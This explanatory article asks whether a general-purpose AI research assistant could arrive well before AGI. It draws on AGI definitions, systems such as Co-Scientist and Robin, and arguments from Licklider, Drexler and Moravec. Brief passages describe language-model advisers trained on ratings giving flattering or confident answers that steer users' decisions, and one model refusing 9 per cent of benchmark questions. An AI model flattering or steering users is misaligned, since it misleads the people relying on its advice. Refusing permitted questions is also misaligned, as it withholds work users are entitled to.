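# Could a General-Purpose AI Research Assistant Arrive Well Before AGI?

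## What is a general-purpose research assistant, and how does it differ from AGI?

A general-purpose AI research assistant is a system that takes questions and bounded tasks from a person in any field and returns work the person can check and use. The person chooses the goals. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a more ambitious goal, a system that matches people across the full range of human abilities. Researchers disagree about whether that range includes physical work and about which people the system has to match.

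Whether the assistant could arrive well before AGI is a forecasting question, and the answer depends a good deal on how one defines the two. Companies have reasons to define them generously. In September 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, launched a model called GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". Asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that AGI was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). ARC Prize, the organisation behind a reasoning test on which the model did extremely well, said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI (吴, 2026, *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*).

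### What the assistant does and what it leaves to the person

Google's Co-Scientist is a working example, described in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026). A scientist gives it a research goal in ordinary language, along with any constraints, such as which experimental techniques to use. Co-Scientist searches the literature and returns hypotheses and experimental plans, with citations. The scientist can add ideas, criticise the results or redirect the search, and decides what to test.

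The definition includes the word "check" because an answer without sources, code or visible reasoning is of little use to a scientist who has to vouch for it. It includes "bounded" because a task without an end point ("find something important in immunology") leaves the system to choose the goal, and a system that takes such tasks is no longer an assistant. OpenAI called a system it announced in September 2026 an "automated research intern", which suggests a similarly junior role.

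At Google DeepMind, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, set out a scale of autonomy on which one can place the assistant. At the bottom, AI is a tool: the person controls the task and hands over the dull parts. Next it is a consultant, which does substantial work but only when a person calls on it. Above that come the collaborator, which shares in setting goals, the expert, which leads while people give feedback, and the fully autonomous agent. The research assistant is a consultant that edges towards collaborator whenever it suggests the next experiment. (Engineers now use "agent" more loosely, for any system that pursues a task over many steps by acting, for example by searching the web or running code. Many research assistants are agents in that looser sense.)

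### From language model to assistant

Today's assistants rest on language models, which are neural networks that engineers first train to predict the next word in a passage of text. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser interviews Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who argues that this seemingly narrow skill is unusual because predicting well requires grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world.

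A model fresh from this stage continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further. According to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding*, OpenAI trained its 2026 model GPT-5.5 on material from human trainers as well as text from the web, and used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to teach it to work through a problem before responding.

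Much of the rest of the assistant's ability comes from tools. The model writes a search query or a short program, ordinary software runs it, and the result is added to the text the model is working from. Search gives the model papers that were not in its training data, and code lets it calculate where it would otherwise guess. *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?* describes how an agent with such tools can inspect data in computational biology, write and debug an analysis, and draw and interpret the plots.

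Co-Scientist divides the work among several agents, all built on Google's Gemini model, which propose hypotheses, criticise them, compare them in a tournament and rework the better ones. Gottweis and colleagues tested what each component contributes, and found that giving the critic a search tool stopped the system from producing ideas that looked new but were implausible. They also found that its hypotheses improved with computing time across 203 research goals, but they measured this by the system's own tournament rating, so the trend may partly reflect biases in its judging. Human experts compared its output with that of three other models on 11 goals and preferred it by a small margin. Its average rank was 2.36 out of four, where having no preference would give 2.5.

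### Four ways to fall short of AGI

A general-purpose research assistant can fall short of AGI by covering fewer subjects, working less independently, sustaining only shorter tasks, or being less capable of physical action. It can fall short in one of these ways without falling short in the others.

Breadth is the easiest to picture. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program, predicts the shapes of proteins better than the best scientists and does nothing else. Morris and colleagues sort systems into just two categories, narrow and general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) thought this too coarse. Their paper, *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, proposed five levels, the highest of which covers every human cognitive task in every domain. A graded scale suits a research assistant better, because the assistant has to handle chemistry, law and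 history but doesn't need to be able to calm a frightened patient.

How independently an AI system works depends partly on what people choose to allow. Morris and colleagues point out that greater ability makes greater autonomy possible but doesn't oblige anyone to grant it, so a company could build an AGI and use it only as a consultant. Because "assistant" describes a role and "AGI" describes a level of ability, one system could be both. The forecasting question therefore matters only for an assistant that lacks some of the abilities of AGI, not for an AGI whose owners limit its autonomy.

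In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo gives several reasons to expect models to have trouble with long tasks. The main one is that the longer a model works on a task, the further it strays from the kinds of situations it was trained on. Training on long tasks also takes more computing power, and the tasks take more real-world time, so developers can gather fewer examples. Length is a crude measure of difficulty, though. Reading an archive and working out the principles of an unfamiliar instrument might each take a month, but the second requires the worker to develop concepts that nobody has written down.

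A system that only reads and types also can't handle physical objects. *Physical AI* (2026) measures the breadth of a "physical AGI" by the variety of tasks, objects, tools, surroundings and robot bodies with which it can act effectively. The paper adds that such a system acts partly to learn things it can use later. A research assistant that can't act physically has to wait for someone else to run physical experiments, which limits what it can find out.

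### What counts as AGI

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". A research assistant does not meet this definition, however capable it is, because a person sets its goals. It might also be excellent at research but poor at most paid jobs. Heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that the principles published by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in April 2026 focus less on a future AGI and more on the present than the charter does.

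DeepMind's 2023 paper "Levels of AGI" defines AGI in a way that makes the gap between it and a research assistant much smaller. Morris and colleagues compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill. A "Competent" AGI reaches at least the 50th percentile on most cognitive tasks, an "Expert" one the 90th and an "Exceptional" one the 99th. They placed the ChatGPT of September 2023 at "Emerging", one level below "Competent". The levels measure what a system can do, regardless of how people deploy it, so a strong assistant could reach "Competent" even if it acted only when asked. However, it would have to learn new skills and know when to ask for help.

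A later DeepMind framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), sets a stricter standard for uneven systems. It divides cognition into ten faculties, including perception, learning, memory and social cognition, and proposes comparing machines with a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. A score below the human median in even one faculty counts as a significant weakness, so a system's excellence in chemistry would not make up for an inability to remember what it learned last week.

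*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) also uses ten domains, taken from a long-established psychological model of human intelligence. It defines an AGI as a system that can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated ...". Each domain is worth 10 points, and a system needs all 100 to qualify. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57. GPT-5 scored 36 out of 40 across general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and on-the-spot reasoning. It scored only 21 out of 60 across the other six domains, which include hearing, vision, speed and several kinds of memory, with zero for storing new long-term memories. This is roughly the profile one would expect of an early research assistant, which would be strong on questions that need knowledge and argument but weak in much else that an educated adult does without effort.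 The models of late 2026 are a good deal stronger than GPT-5, so these scores are out of date.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) observes that this definition omits autonomous agency and does not specify whether performing tasks on request is enough. If it is, a machine that never acts without a prompt could score 100.

Ngo treats AGI as a scale. A system is a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t* to do them. The time limit applies only to the experts. A 1-minute AGI would have to beat them at tasks such as looking up facts or answering questions about a short passage. At one hour the tasks include exams, diagnoses and legal opinions, and at one day they include reviewing scientific papers and running experiments. At one month they include making novel discoveries and supervising large projects, and a 1-year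 AGI would beat people at practically everything. Much of what a scientist would give an assistant falls between an hour and a day on this scale. An assistant could therefore meet Ngo's definition for a small *t* long before it met it for a large one, provided that it also did well at the negotiation and therapy on his list.

Most of these definitions leave out physical work. Morris and colleagues say it adds to a system's generality but isn't required for AGI, Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately exclude motor skills, and Ngo's definition covers only cognitive tasks. Burnell and colleagues are less clear, since their taxonomy of abilities includes control of a body or a robot. OpenAI's charter is ambiguous. Its definition would seem to include robots, because a large share of paid work is manual. Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant this, because it closed its robotics research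 division in 2021, but that is weak evidence of what the charter meant in 2018. Other tests explicitly include physical tasks. The psychologist Gary Marcus has proposed that an AGI should be able to cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, and the forecasting site Metaculus includes a robotic assembly task in its criteria for general AI.

### One question, step by step

*Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of the same name that the team built at the research organisation FutureHouse. The team asked it whether an existing drug could treat dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. Robin reviewed 151 papers and proposed ten mechanisms that might drive the disease, each with a laboratory test. A language model then ranked the proposals by comparing them in pairs. The top-ranked proposal was to help a layer of cells behind the retina swallow debris. Robin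 then reviewed about 400 papers on that process and on treatments for the disease, listed 30 existing drugs, and ranked them in the same way.

Human researchers then chose the top five candidates, replaced the test material that Robin had suggested with fluorescent beads that were easier to get, and did the bench work. Robin only outlines experiments, so a scientist still has to write the exact protocols. The researchers uploaded the measurements, and Robin's data-analysis agent wrote the code to interpret them. The agent can run the same analysis ten times and pool the results, because runs on identical data sometimes give different results. Robin then suggested a follow-up experiment and a second round of drugs. The team tested ten of them, and the best was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma.

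Robin estimated that ripasudil increased the cells' uptake 7.5-fold, while a human analysis put the increase at 1.75-fold. Both found an improvement, but a fourfold difference in its size could easily change a laboratory's decision about whether to continue, and nobody would have known about the difference without the human check.

In a similar exercise, Co-Scientist proposed drugs for acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Thirty experts picked the most promising proposals, and three of the five drugs the team then tested were active against the cancer in the laboratory, according to AACR's *Eye on AI* (2026). The experts deserve some of the credit for that hit rate.

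The table compares the assistant with two more capable systems. An independent AI researcher chooses its own question and carries the study through to a result. A full AGI can do anything a person in the laboratory can.

| Step | Research assistant | Independent AI researcher | Full AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the disease and the goal | Scientist chooses | Yes | Yes |
| Search the literature | Yes | Yes | Yes |
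| Choose a mechanism and a laboratory test | Proposes; scientist approves | Yes | Yes |
| List and rank candidate drugs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Decide which drugs to test | Scientist decides | Yes | Yes |
| Write an exact protocol | Drafts; scientist completes | Yes | Yes |
| Handle the cells and run the test | People do this | People or laboratory robots do this on its instructions | Yes, if the definition counts physical work |
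| Analyse the measurements | Yes; scientist checks | Yes | Yes |
| Choose the next experiment, or stop | Suggests; scientist decides | Yes | Yes |

A research assistant differs from an independent researcher mainly in who makes the decisions and vouches for the results. Robin is an assistant by this standard, and *The more you automate, the less you see* lists it among systems that neither write nor review papers. Developers have automated more of the process in research that needs no laboratory bench. *Closing the Empirical Loop* describes a team of agents, directed by a single coordinating agent, that runs studies with human participants from start to finish.

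The columns for the independent researcher and the AGI differ only in the bench work. Most of what AGI adds is outside this example, such as training the laboratory's students or negotiating with the drug's manufacturer. For all three systems, a successful test in a dish is an early stage, since any treatment would still have to pass preclinical tests and clinical trials, as Nature Asia noted when the Robin and Co-Scientist papers appeared in *Nature* in May 2026.

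## Why expect such an assistant before AGI?

In 1960, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider predicted that people and computers would do science together for a good while before computers could do it alone. Half a century later, other people proposed similar designs because they were worried about the safety of very capable AI. Some of these proposals are not forecasts, because they limit only what people allow a machine to do and leave open what it could do.

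### From symbiosis to AI services

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) describes how in 1957 he tried to log what he did in the hours he regarded as work. He found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He looked things up, calculated, plotted graphs and taught an assistant how to plot them. Once he needed to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech over noise, but no two experimenters had defined the speech-to-noise ratio the same way. He spent several hours making the figures comparable and then only a few seconds reading off the answer. He was his own only subject and admitted that the sampling was inadequate, but many researchers would recognise his experience.

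Licklider proposed handing this work to the computer. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, judge the results and deal with the rare situations that no program covered. The computer would turn hypotheses into models, test them against data, plot graphs and answer questions. He conceded that machines might eventually outdo the brain at most things, but expected "a fairly long interim" first. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking alone before 1980. Licklider reckoned that this left five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, though "the 15 may be 10 or 500".

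He was right about the interim but wrong about much of the division of labour. He thought computers would never hold the whole technical literature, and expected people to remember that somebody had done relevant work in about 1947. Finding such a paper is now one of the assistant's easier tasks. He also expected people to propose the hypotheses, but Co-Scientist and Robin both do this.

Licklider thought language might be the most serious obstacle, because people give each other goals while computers needed every step spelled out. Language models have largely removed that obstacle, but only after about six decades, although spreadsheets and search engines provided much of what he asked for sooner. This delay matters for the forecast because an assistant could arrive before AGI, but only shortly before it.

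Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom had a different concern in *Thinking inside the box* (2012). They saw no strong reason for AI to stop at the human level, and asked whether a superintelligent system would be safer if it could affect the world only by answering questions. They called such a system an Oracle AI and found that even this would be hard to control. Today's research assistants are not strictly oracles. Steven Byrnes used the same definition in *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research* (2019) and added that an oracle probably wouldn't have an internet connection, whereas a research assistant would be much less useful without one.

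The idea of tool AI fits them better. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed it in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), a critique of an organisation that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. His example, reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one for the user to take, change or ignore.

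Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs with the same first step: use the existing data to calculate which action would maximise some quantity. An agent then carries out that action. A tool instead displays it, along with its likely consequences and the other actions that scored well. If programmers can separate the two steps, they can choose which second step to write. A tool could also have a few approved ways of collecting more data, such as querying a search engine. In his view this differed from the usual picture of an oracle, which was an agent with goals of its own that people had shut in a box. (Critics replied that people would turn tools into agents, because agents can do more. Yoshua Bengio's later "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict but not act, belongs to the same family as Karnofsky's tool.)

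Neither proposal implies that the assistant would arrive before AGI. An oracle could be smarter than any human, and Karnofsky wrote of a "tool-AGI". Both proposals show that an AI can be useful in a limited role, without acting, but not that such an AI would be easier to build.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler suggested that high-level AI services would precede AGI agents. A service performs a bounded task for a client, as a translation program does. In this model, the collection of services as a whole is general, and it includes the service of developing new ones. Drexler said in an EA Global talk, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), that "Comprehensive" in "Comprehensive AI Services" plays the same role as "General" in AGI.

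Drexler's main reason was that developing a system and using it are separate jobs. A translation program doesn't need to contain the machinery for building translation programs, so it can be simpler than an agent that rewrites itself. He also thought that once AI services met most of the demand, people would have little to gain from building such an agent.

The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Book Review* (2019), explained Drexler's model using the AI of the day. Google Translate and the Go-playing program AlphaGo were separate systems, and in Drexler's future nobody could ask a service that ran presidential campaigns to design a rocket. This part of the model no longer fits, because a single language model now translates, writes code and will discuss rocket design if asked. The idea of bounded roles still holds, since the same model can translate for one user and debug for another. But developers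 did not have to assemble a general system from narrow parts. That made a general-purpose assistant easier to build than Drexler's account implied, and it probably also narrowed the gap between such an assistant and AGI.

### Text is plentiful and records of physical skill are not

The argument from data has three premises. Current methods learn mostly from very large numbers of examples. People have already written down much of what a research assistant needs to know. Nobody has made a comparable record of how to handle objects. If all three are true, systems that read and write should become capable well before systems that also handle objects.

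*Teach and Grow* (2026), a paper on robot learning, explains the difference. Language models learn from text, code and books that people produced for their own purposes. Developers pay to clean and process this material, but they don't have to run a machine to create each sentence. A robot's training data has to match what the robot sensed with how it moved, what it touched and what happened next, and someone has to run a robot or a simulator to produce it. The most useful data often records things going wrong, such as near collisions and unstable grasps, which a set of successful demonstrations is likely to omit.

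Far less data is available for training robots than for training language models. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) estimates that OXE, a major open collection of robot data, contains about 1/200,000 as many tokens (the pieces into which models divide data) as a large language-model corpus. In *How to Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025), the roboticist Ken Goldberg converts words and images into time and estimates that large vision-language models train on roughly 100,000 years of data.

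Companies are trying to close the data gap. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a model trained on more than 100,000 hours of real manipulation, which people recorded with hand-held grippers instead of robots. That is about 11 years of continuous recording, or roughly 1/9,000 of Goldberg's 100,000 years. The comparison is crude, because an hour of reading and an hour of gripping things don't teach the same amount. Still, it suggests that the shortage is more a matter of money and time than a permanent barrier. Goldberg argued in an editorial, *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025), that old-fashioned engineering could close the gap, in which case robots might need far less than 100,000 years of data.

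More recordings of the same kind may not be enough, however. Scott Kuindersma, formerly of Boston Dynamics, said in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026) that video and human demonstrations lack many of the signals a robot needs to control force intelligently. A robot writing on a whiteboard has to press gently into the board while holding the pen firmly along its surface, but a video shows only the pen's path, not the pressure. Carolina Parada, head of robotics at Google DeepMind, thought more work would very likely remain even with an internet-sized supply of position data.

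The philosopher Michael Polanyi remarked that we know more than we can tell, and this applies to research. Papers rarely explain why an experienced scientist found one project dull and another promising, and they leave out most of the attempts that failed. Language models have learned an enormous range of facts, methods and styles of argument from text, but it is much less clear whether they can learn from it a sense of which problems are worth pursuing.

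The data argument also depends heavily on the definition of AGI, because it gives a reason to expect the assistant before a system that has to do physical work. The definitions of Morris and colleagues and Hendrycks and colleagues don't require motor skills, so under either one a shortage of robot data need not delay AGI.

### Moravec's paradox

A more famous argument supports the same order. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or even impossible to make them see and move about as well as a one-year-old. The observation that tasks easy for people are often hard for machines, and vice versa, is now known as Moravec's paradox.

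Moravec's explanation was that evolution has refined seeing and moving for something like a billion years, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. On this view, reasoning feels hard because evolution has had little time to make people good at it. If he is right, machines should master much of a scientist's desk work before they master a technician's bench work.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan disputes this in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*. He points out that nobody has tested the claim by plotting a sample of tasks by their difficulty for people and for machines. Researchers ignore tasks that are easy for both, such as playing noughts and crosses, and mostly avoid those that are hard for both, such as predicting hit songs or reading undeciphered scripts. With those two groups left out, the remaining tasks will show a strong negative correlation whether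 or not the full set does.

Narayanan also disputes that reasoning was ever easy for computers. Moravec had in mind programs such as STRIPS, from the 1970s, which could plan how to stack blocks by following explicit rules. Such programs worked only in closed worlds, because open-ended reasoning needs common sense. Narayanan's counterexample among the supposedly hard abilities is vision, an ancient ability that was a standard illustration of the paradox until deep learning on graphics chips produced a breakthrough in object recognition around 2012.

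These are good objections to treating the paradox as a law, but the prediction about research assistants was roughly right. The supply of data explains this better than evolution does. Photographs are plentiful online, and computer vision improved quickly even though eyesight evolved long ago. Rule-based programs failed at common sense, but later models could largely learn it from text. If data supply is the explanation, an easy way to record or simulate touch could change the order in which AI acquires skills. Moravec's explanation gives no reason to expect that change.

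### Does understanding need a body?

Critics have long denied that text could be enough. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named this the symbol grounding problem in 1990. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Each definition would lead only to more symbols, never to the things they refer to. Harnad concluded that some symbols have to connect to the world through the senses before the rest can mean anything.

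The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had made a broader case in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He argued that people rely on bodily skill and a background sense of what is relevant, and that no list of facts and rules could capture either. His target was AI built from explicit rules, and that programme's failures largely supported his argument. Language models don't run on handwritten rules, so that part of his critique doesn't apply to them. They are also harder to reconcile with his view, because they have acquired a good deal of what looks like a sense of relevance without having a body.

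Emily Bender and Alexander Koller updated the argument for language models in 2020 with a story about an octopus. Two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns which messages tend to follow which, and eventually cuts in and impersonates one of them. It manages small talk, but then the other islander reports that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has never seen a stick or a bear and can't help. Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning, which they defined as the relation between words and what speakers use them to convey.

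They also tried the bear question on GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and its replies would not have helped someone facing a bear. Later models give sensible advice on this and on many other practical problems phrased in new ways, so the story has failed as a prediction about behaviour. One reason may be that the octopus overheard two people chatting, while language models have read thousands of descriptions of sticks, bears and improvised weapons.

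The claim about meaning is harder to judge. Developers now train models on images, human ratings and the results of running code as well as text, so Bender and Koller can fairly say that these systems are no longer trained only on form. Roboticists still debate the claim. Brown University's *Elephants Don't Write Sonnets* (2026), by members of a robotics laboratory, argues that a profound gap remains behind the models' fluency.

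The definition of the assistant, however, requires work that a person can check and use, but not understanding. The embodiment objection therefore matters only if the lack of a body makes the work worse. In laboratory science it sometimes does, as when Robin's users replaced the test material it had suggested with one that was easier to get. A system that has only a laboratory's published methods to work from will miss things that anyone would learn in a week there. This is a reason to expect weaker advice about physical experiments than about statistics or history, but it doesn't imply that no such assistant will arrive.

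### A person can supply goals, judgement and hands

Licklider's division of labour suggests why an assistant could arrive before AGI. AGI needs every ability on the list, but an assistant needs only some of them because it works with a person who has the rest. Developers can therefore release an assistant as soon as the easier abilities are good enough, while the hardest ones are still missing.

Licklider's figures suggest how much time this could save. If 85 of every 100 working hours are clerical and a machine takes over all of them, the person finishes in 15 hours, about 6.7 times as fast. If the machine only halves the clerical hours, the person finishes in 57.5 hours, about 1.7 times as fast. Better clerical help can't raise the gain above 6.7 times, because removing the remaining 15 hours would take a system that could choose goals and judge results by itself. A biologist who spends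 most of the week at the bench would gain much less than Licklider, who mostly needed graphs.

The division works only if question answering can be separated from the rest of intelligence, and for decades many researchers doubted that it could. They called some problems "AI-complete", meaning that solving any one of them would require solving all of artificial intelligence. In 1960 the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel illustrated the difficulty with the sentence "The box was in the pen", from a story about a boy looking for his toy box. To translate "pen" correctly, a machine has to know that a toy box fits inside a playpen but not inside a writing pen. Since any fact might settle some ambiguity, a good translator would need something like a universal encyclopaedia, and Bar-Hillel did not think anyone could build one. If translating a children's story requires that much knowledge, answering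 arbitrary questions about science should require at least as much.

Fanya Montalvo coined the term "AI-complete" by analogy with "NP-complete", which describes a family of computing problems, many of them about finding the best schedule or route. The analogy makes the idea seem better supported than it is. Computer scientists have proved that a fast method for any NP-complete problem would yield a fast method for all the others, but nobody has proved a similar link between tasks such as translation and comforting a child. "AI-complete" expresses a suspicion that the abilities behind such tasks come together, which may prove wrong for particular tasks.

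Computer vision and the understanding of ordinary language both used to appear on lists of AI-complete problems, those thought to require general intelligence. Language models now handle a great deal of both, yet GPT-5 was still far from AGI as Hendrycks and colleagues define it. It seems much more plausible that these problems never required the whole of intelligence than that a system that couldn't remember yesterday's conversation had it.

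Drexler had anticipated part of this answer. He accepted that translation could benefit from deep knowledge of psychology, history and engineering, but noted that the task is still to turn one text into another and then stop. A system can need encyclopaedic knowledge without needing ambitions, a body or a life history. Bar-Hillel was right that translation requires such knowledge, and the internet turned out to be an adequate source of it.

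A narrower version of the objection is still open. Alexander noted that some tasks, such as planning a defence against a nuclear attack, have few past examples to learn from. People approach them with common sense drawn from thousands of other areas. Drexler replied that such work might need new kinds of AI that can learn as they go, but that it would still be a service. Even if it is, this reply may undermine the argument that the assistant would arrive well before AGI, because an assistant that can learn a new field as it works and reason well about unprecedented problems has some of the abilities that separate today's systems from AGI.

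How much this matters depends on what the assistant is expected to do. An assistant can give useful answers to most of a working scientist's questions without being good at everything, as language models have shown. But one that can answer any question a scientist might ask, including those nobody knows how to approach, may well be AI-complete in the original sense. Much of the disagreement about whether the assistant will arrive "well before" AGI comes from people having different versions of it in mind.

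### Checking an answer is often easier than producing it

Plenty of intellectual work is easier to check than to do. Most people need a while to find two whole numbers greater than one that multiply to give 8,051, but they can check 83 and 97 with one multiplication. Similarly, a programmer can run a suggested fix, a historian can open the cited letter, and Licklider could see the pattern in his data as soon as someone had plotted it. When checking is easy, an assistant can be useful before it is good enough to trust, and a person may still be able to confirm an answer they could never have produced.

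Easy checking also helps during training. Narayanan suggests that machines became superb at chess because they could play millions of games and get immediate, accurate feedback on which ones they had won. No equivalent feedback exists for legal arguments. He proposes that a lack of such "verifiers", rather than anything about biology, may be what limits machine reasoning. This fits well with recent progress, which has been fastest in mathematics and programming, where software can check a formal proof or run a test. It also means that models tend to be strongest at tasks where users can most easily check the output.

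The premise fails for some of the questions researchers most want to ask. If an assistant reports that nobody has tried a certain experiment, researchers have to repeat the search to confirm it. Checking a statistical analysis can mean redoing it, as it did for Robin's users. Researchers can only really test a ten-year research strategy by following it for ten years.

One commenter on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* saw a related weakness in the Google Maps example. A driver can judge a set of directions, but the commenter argued that most of the benefit of a very capable adviser would come from big, complicated plans that people follow without really understanding them. As assistants improve, more of their best work will be of this kind, so people could become less able to check the advice as it becomes more valuable. Today's assistants provide little evidence about this, because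 most of what people ask them for is still within some expert's competence.

### A fallible adviser can be useful where a fallible agent is not

Suppose a system proposes ten experiments, one excellent and nine poor. A scientist who can tell them apart spends an hour reading and gains an excellent experiment, but a laboratory that automatically ran all ten would waste most of its budget. A system with this error rate is worth having as an adviser but perhaps not as an autonomous researcher, so the adviser can be ready for use earlier, even if both are built on the same model.

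The argument assumes that people have time to read the assistant's advice before acting. Drexler noted that in markets and on battlefields, the advantage of reacting faster can push people to give machines tactical control despite the risks. For strategic decisions, the stakes are higher, speed matters less and people can evaluate the advice, so the pressure to hand over control is weaker. Most research resembles strategy in this respect, and a cell biologist who takes a few days to consider a suggestion loses very little.

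It also assumes that bad advice looks no better than good advice. Karnofsky thought a tool would have no reason to trick its user, just as Google Maps gains nothing when a driver accepts its route. There is more reason to worry about language models, because developers train them partly on people's ratings, and people sometimes rate answers highly just for being confident or flattering. The user then has to catch errors in text that training has made pleasant to read.

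To avoid this, Drexler proposed that developers reward an adviser for accurately predicting what would happen if the client chose each option. The adviser would then gain nothing by influencing the choice, whereas rewarding it for good outcomes would give it an incentive to steer the client's decisions. Drexler admitted, though, that competition might still favour systems whose messages are "perversely appealing".

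People already use assistants that make mistakes they would never accept from an autonomous system, which supports the main claim. But experience so far hasn't shown how many of those mistakes users miss, and whether checking is worth the effort depends on that as well as on how often the assistant is wrong.

### Software spreads faster than robots

The last argument is that software is easier to deploy than robots. A company can offer a trained model to anyone with a phone or a computer, and the main limit is the supply of chips. Each robot has to be built, and it needs space, maintenance and someone to make sure it doesn't hurt anyone. A research assistant that works through a screen should therefore reach most of the world's scientists long before capable robots reach most laboratories.

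This is hard to dispute as a claim about access, but an assistant can be on every scientist's computer and still change little about how laboratories work. Narayanan stresses that even breakthrough technologies spread slowly, because the surrounding infrastructure and habits take time to change. Factories took about 40 years to replace steam with electric power. Waymo began testing self-driving cars on public roads more than 15 years ago, and people are only now noticing them. Research has similar obstacles, such as rules about confidential data and journals' policies on AI-written text.

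The argument from deployment speed is also weaker evidence about the order of arrival than the others, because whether AGI exists doesn't depend on how many copies there are. A single machine that could do everything a person can do would count as AGI once someone demonstrated it, even if the second took another five years to build. Deployment can still affect the order indirectly, since a product with many paying users brings in money and feedback for building the next version, and language models have had far more of both than humanoid robots.

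## How well must it reason, and in how many fields?

Scientists need different kinds of help. A chemist might ask which solvent suits a well-known reaction, which somebody already knows. She might ask how to make a molecule that nobody has made. Or she might ask whether to spend another two years on a disappointing project, and she could never establish for certain by experiment that she chose well.

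The standard a research assistant has to meet depends on the kind of question. On questions with known answers, it should be nearly as good as a specialist, because a chemist could email a specialist instead. On unsolved problems, it can fail most of the time and still be valuable, as long as somebody can recognise the successes. On matters of judgement, it should do at least as well as a sensible colleague, though this is much harder to check.

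### Questions that specialists can already answer

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI built Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) to be much harder than older exams. Leading models already scored above 90 per cent on popular tests such as MMLU, which covers dozens of subjects, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026).

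To make *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) asked nearly 1,000 experts for questions from the edge of their own fields, each with a definite answer that a quick web search wouldn't turn up. Contributors tried each question on several leading models, and the organisers rejected those the models could answer. After more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 questions had passed this filter, and expert reviewers chose from those. The finished exam has 2,500 questions. One is about how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports, another requires translating a Palmyrene inscription from a tombstone, and hardly anyone could answer both.

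The best model on the full set in early 2025, OpenAI's o1, scored 8.0 per cent. This understated its ability, because the organisers had kept only questions that models of its generation tended to get wrong. Scores then rose quickly. In early 2026 *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a paper comparing human and machine reasoning, put the top public score at about 38 per cent. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 later reached 53 per cent in independent testing, even though it refused to answer 9 per cent of the questions. In November 2026 its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 74.2 per cent with tools, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The rise is far too large for tools alone to explain, though its exact size is uncertain because the testers differed and only some of the models had tools.

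Fable 5.2's score of 74.2 per cent may also be closer to the highest achievable score than it looks. Phan and colleagues estimated that experts disagreed with the official answer on 15.4 per cent of questions. If all those official answers were wrong, a candidate who knew everything would score about 85 per cent. Some of them are presumably right, so this is only a rough guide. The Center for AI Safety now maintains a corrected version, HLE-Rolling, which Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* presents as a replacement once models reach the original's noise ceiling.

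A smaller corrected version, HLE-Diamond, has 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. When the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) ran models on it without tools in October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with 68 per cent. Opus scored 78 per cent on the reasoning half and 58 per cent on the knowledge half. GPT-6 Astra also scored 78 per cent on reasoning but only 50 per cent on knowledge. Both models did better on reasoning than on knowledge, which is good news for a research assistant because a model that can reason but lacks a fact can often look it up.

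Phan and colleagues warned that even a very high score on their test would not by itself show an ability to do research. They excluded open-ended questions, and researchers rarely receive problems that an expert has already refined to have exactly one answer.

A physics test called CritPt comes closer to ordinary research. *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (2025) describes its problems, all written from scratch so that nobody could find the answers online. Some change a published result and require the model to work out what follows. Others apply a known method to a particular physical system, or require a difficult intermediate step that a published paper left out. A supervisor might give any of these to a doctoral student. The answers are numbers, formulas or short programs, which makes lucky guesses unlikely.

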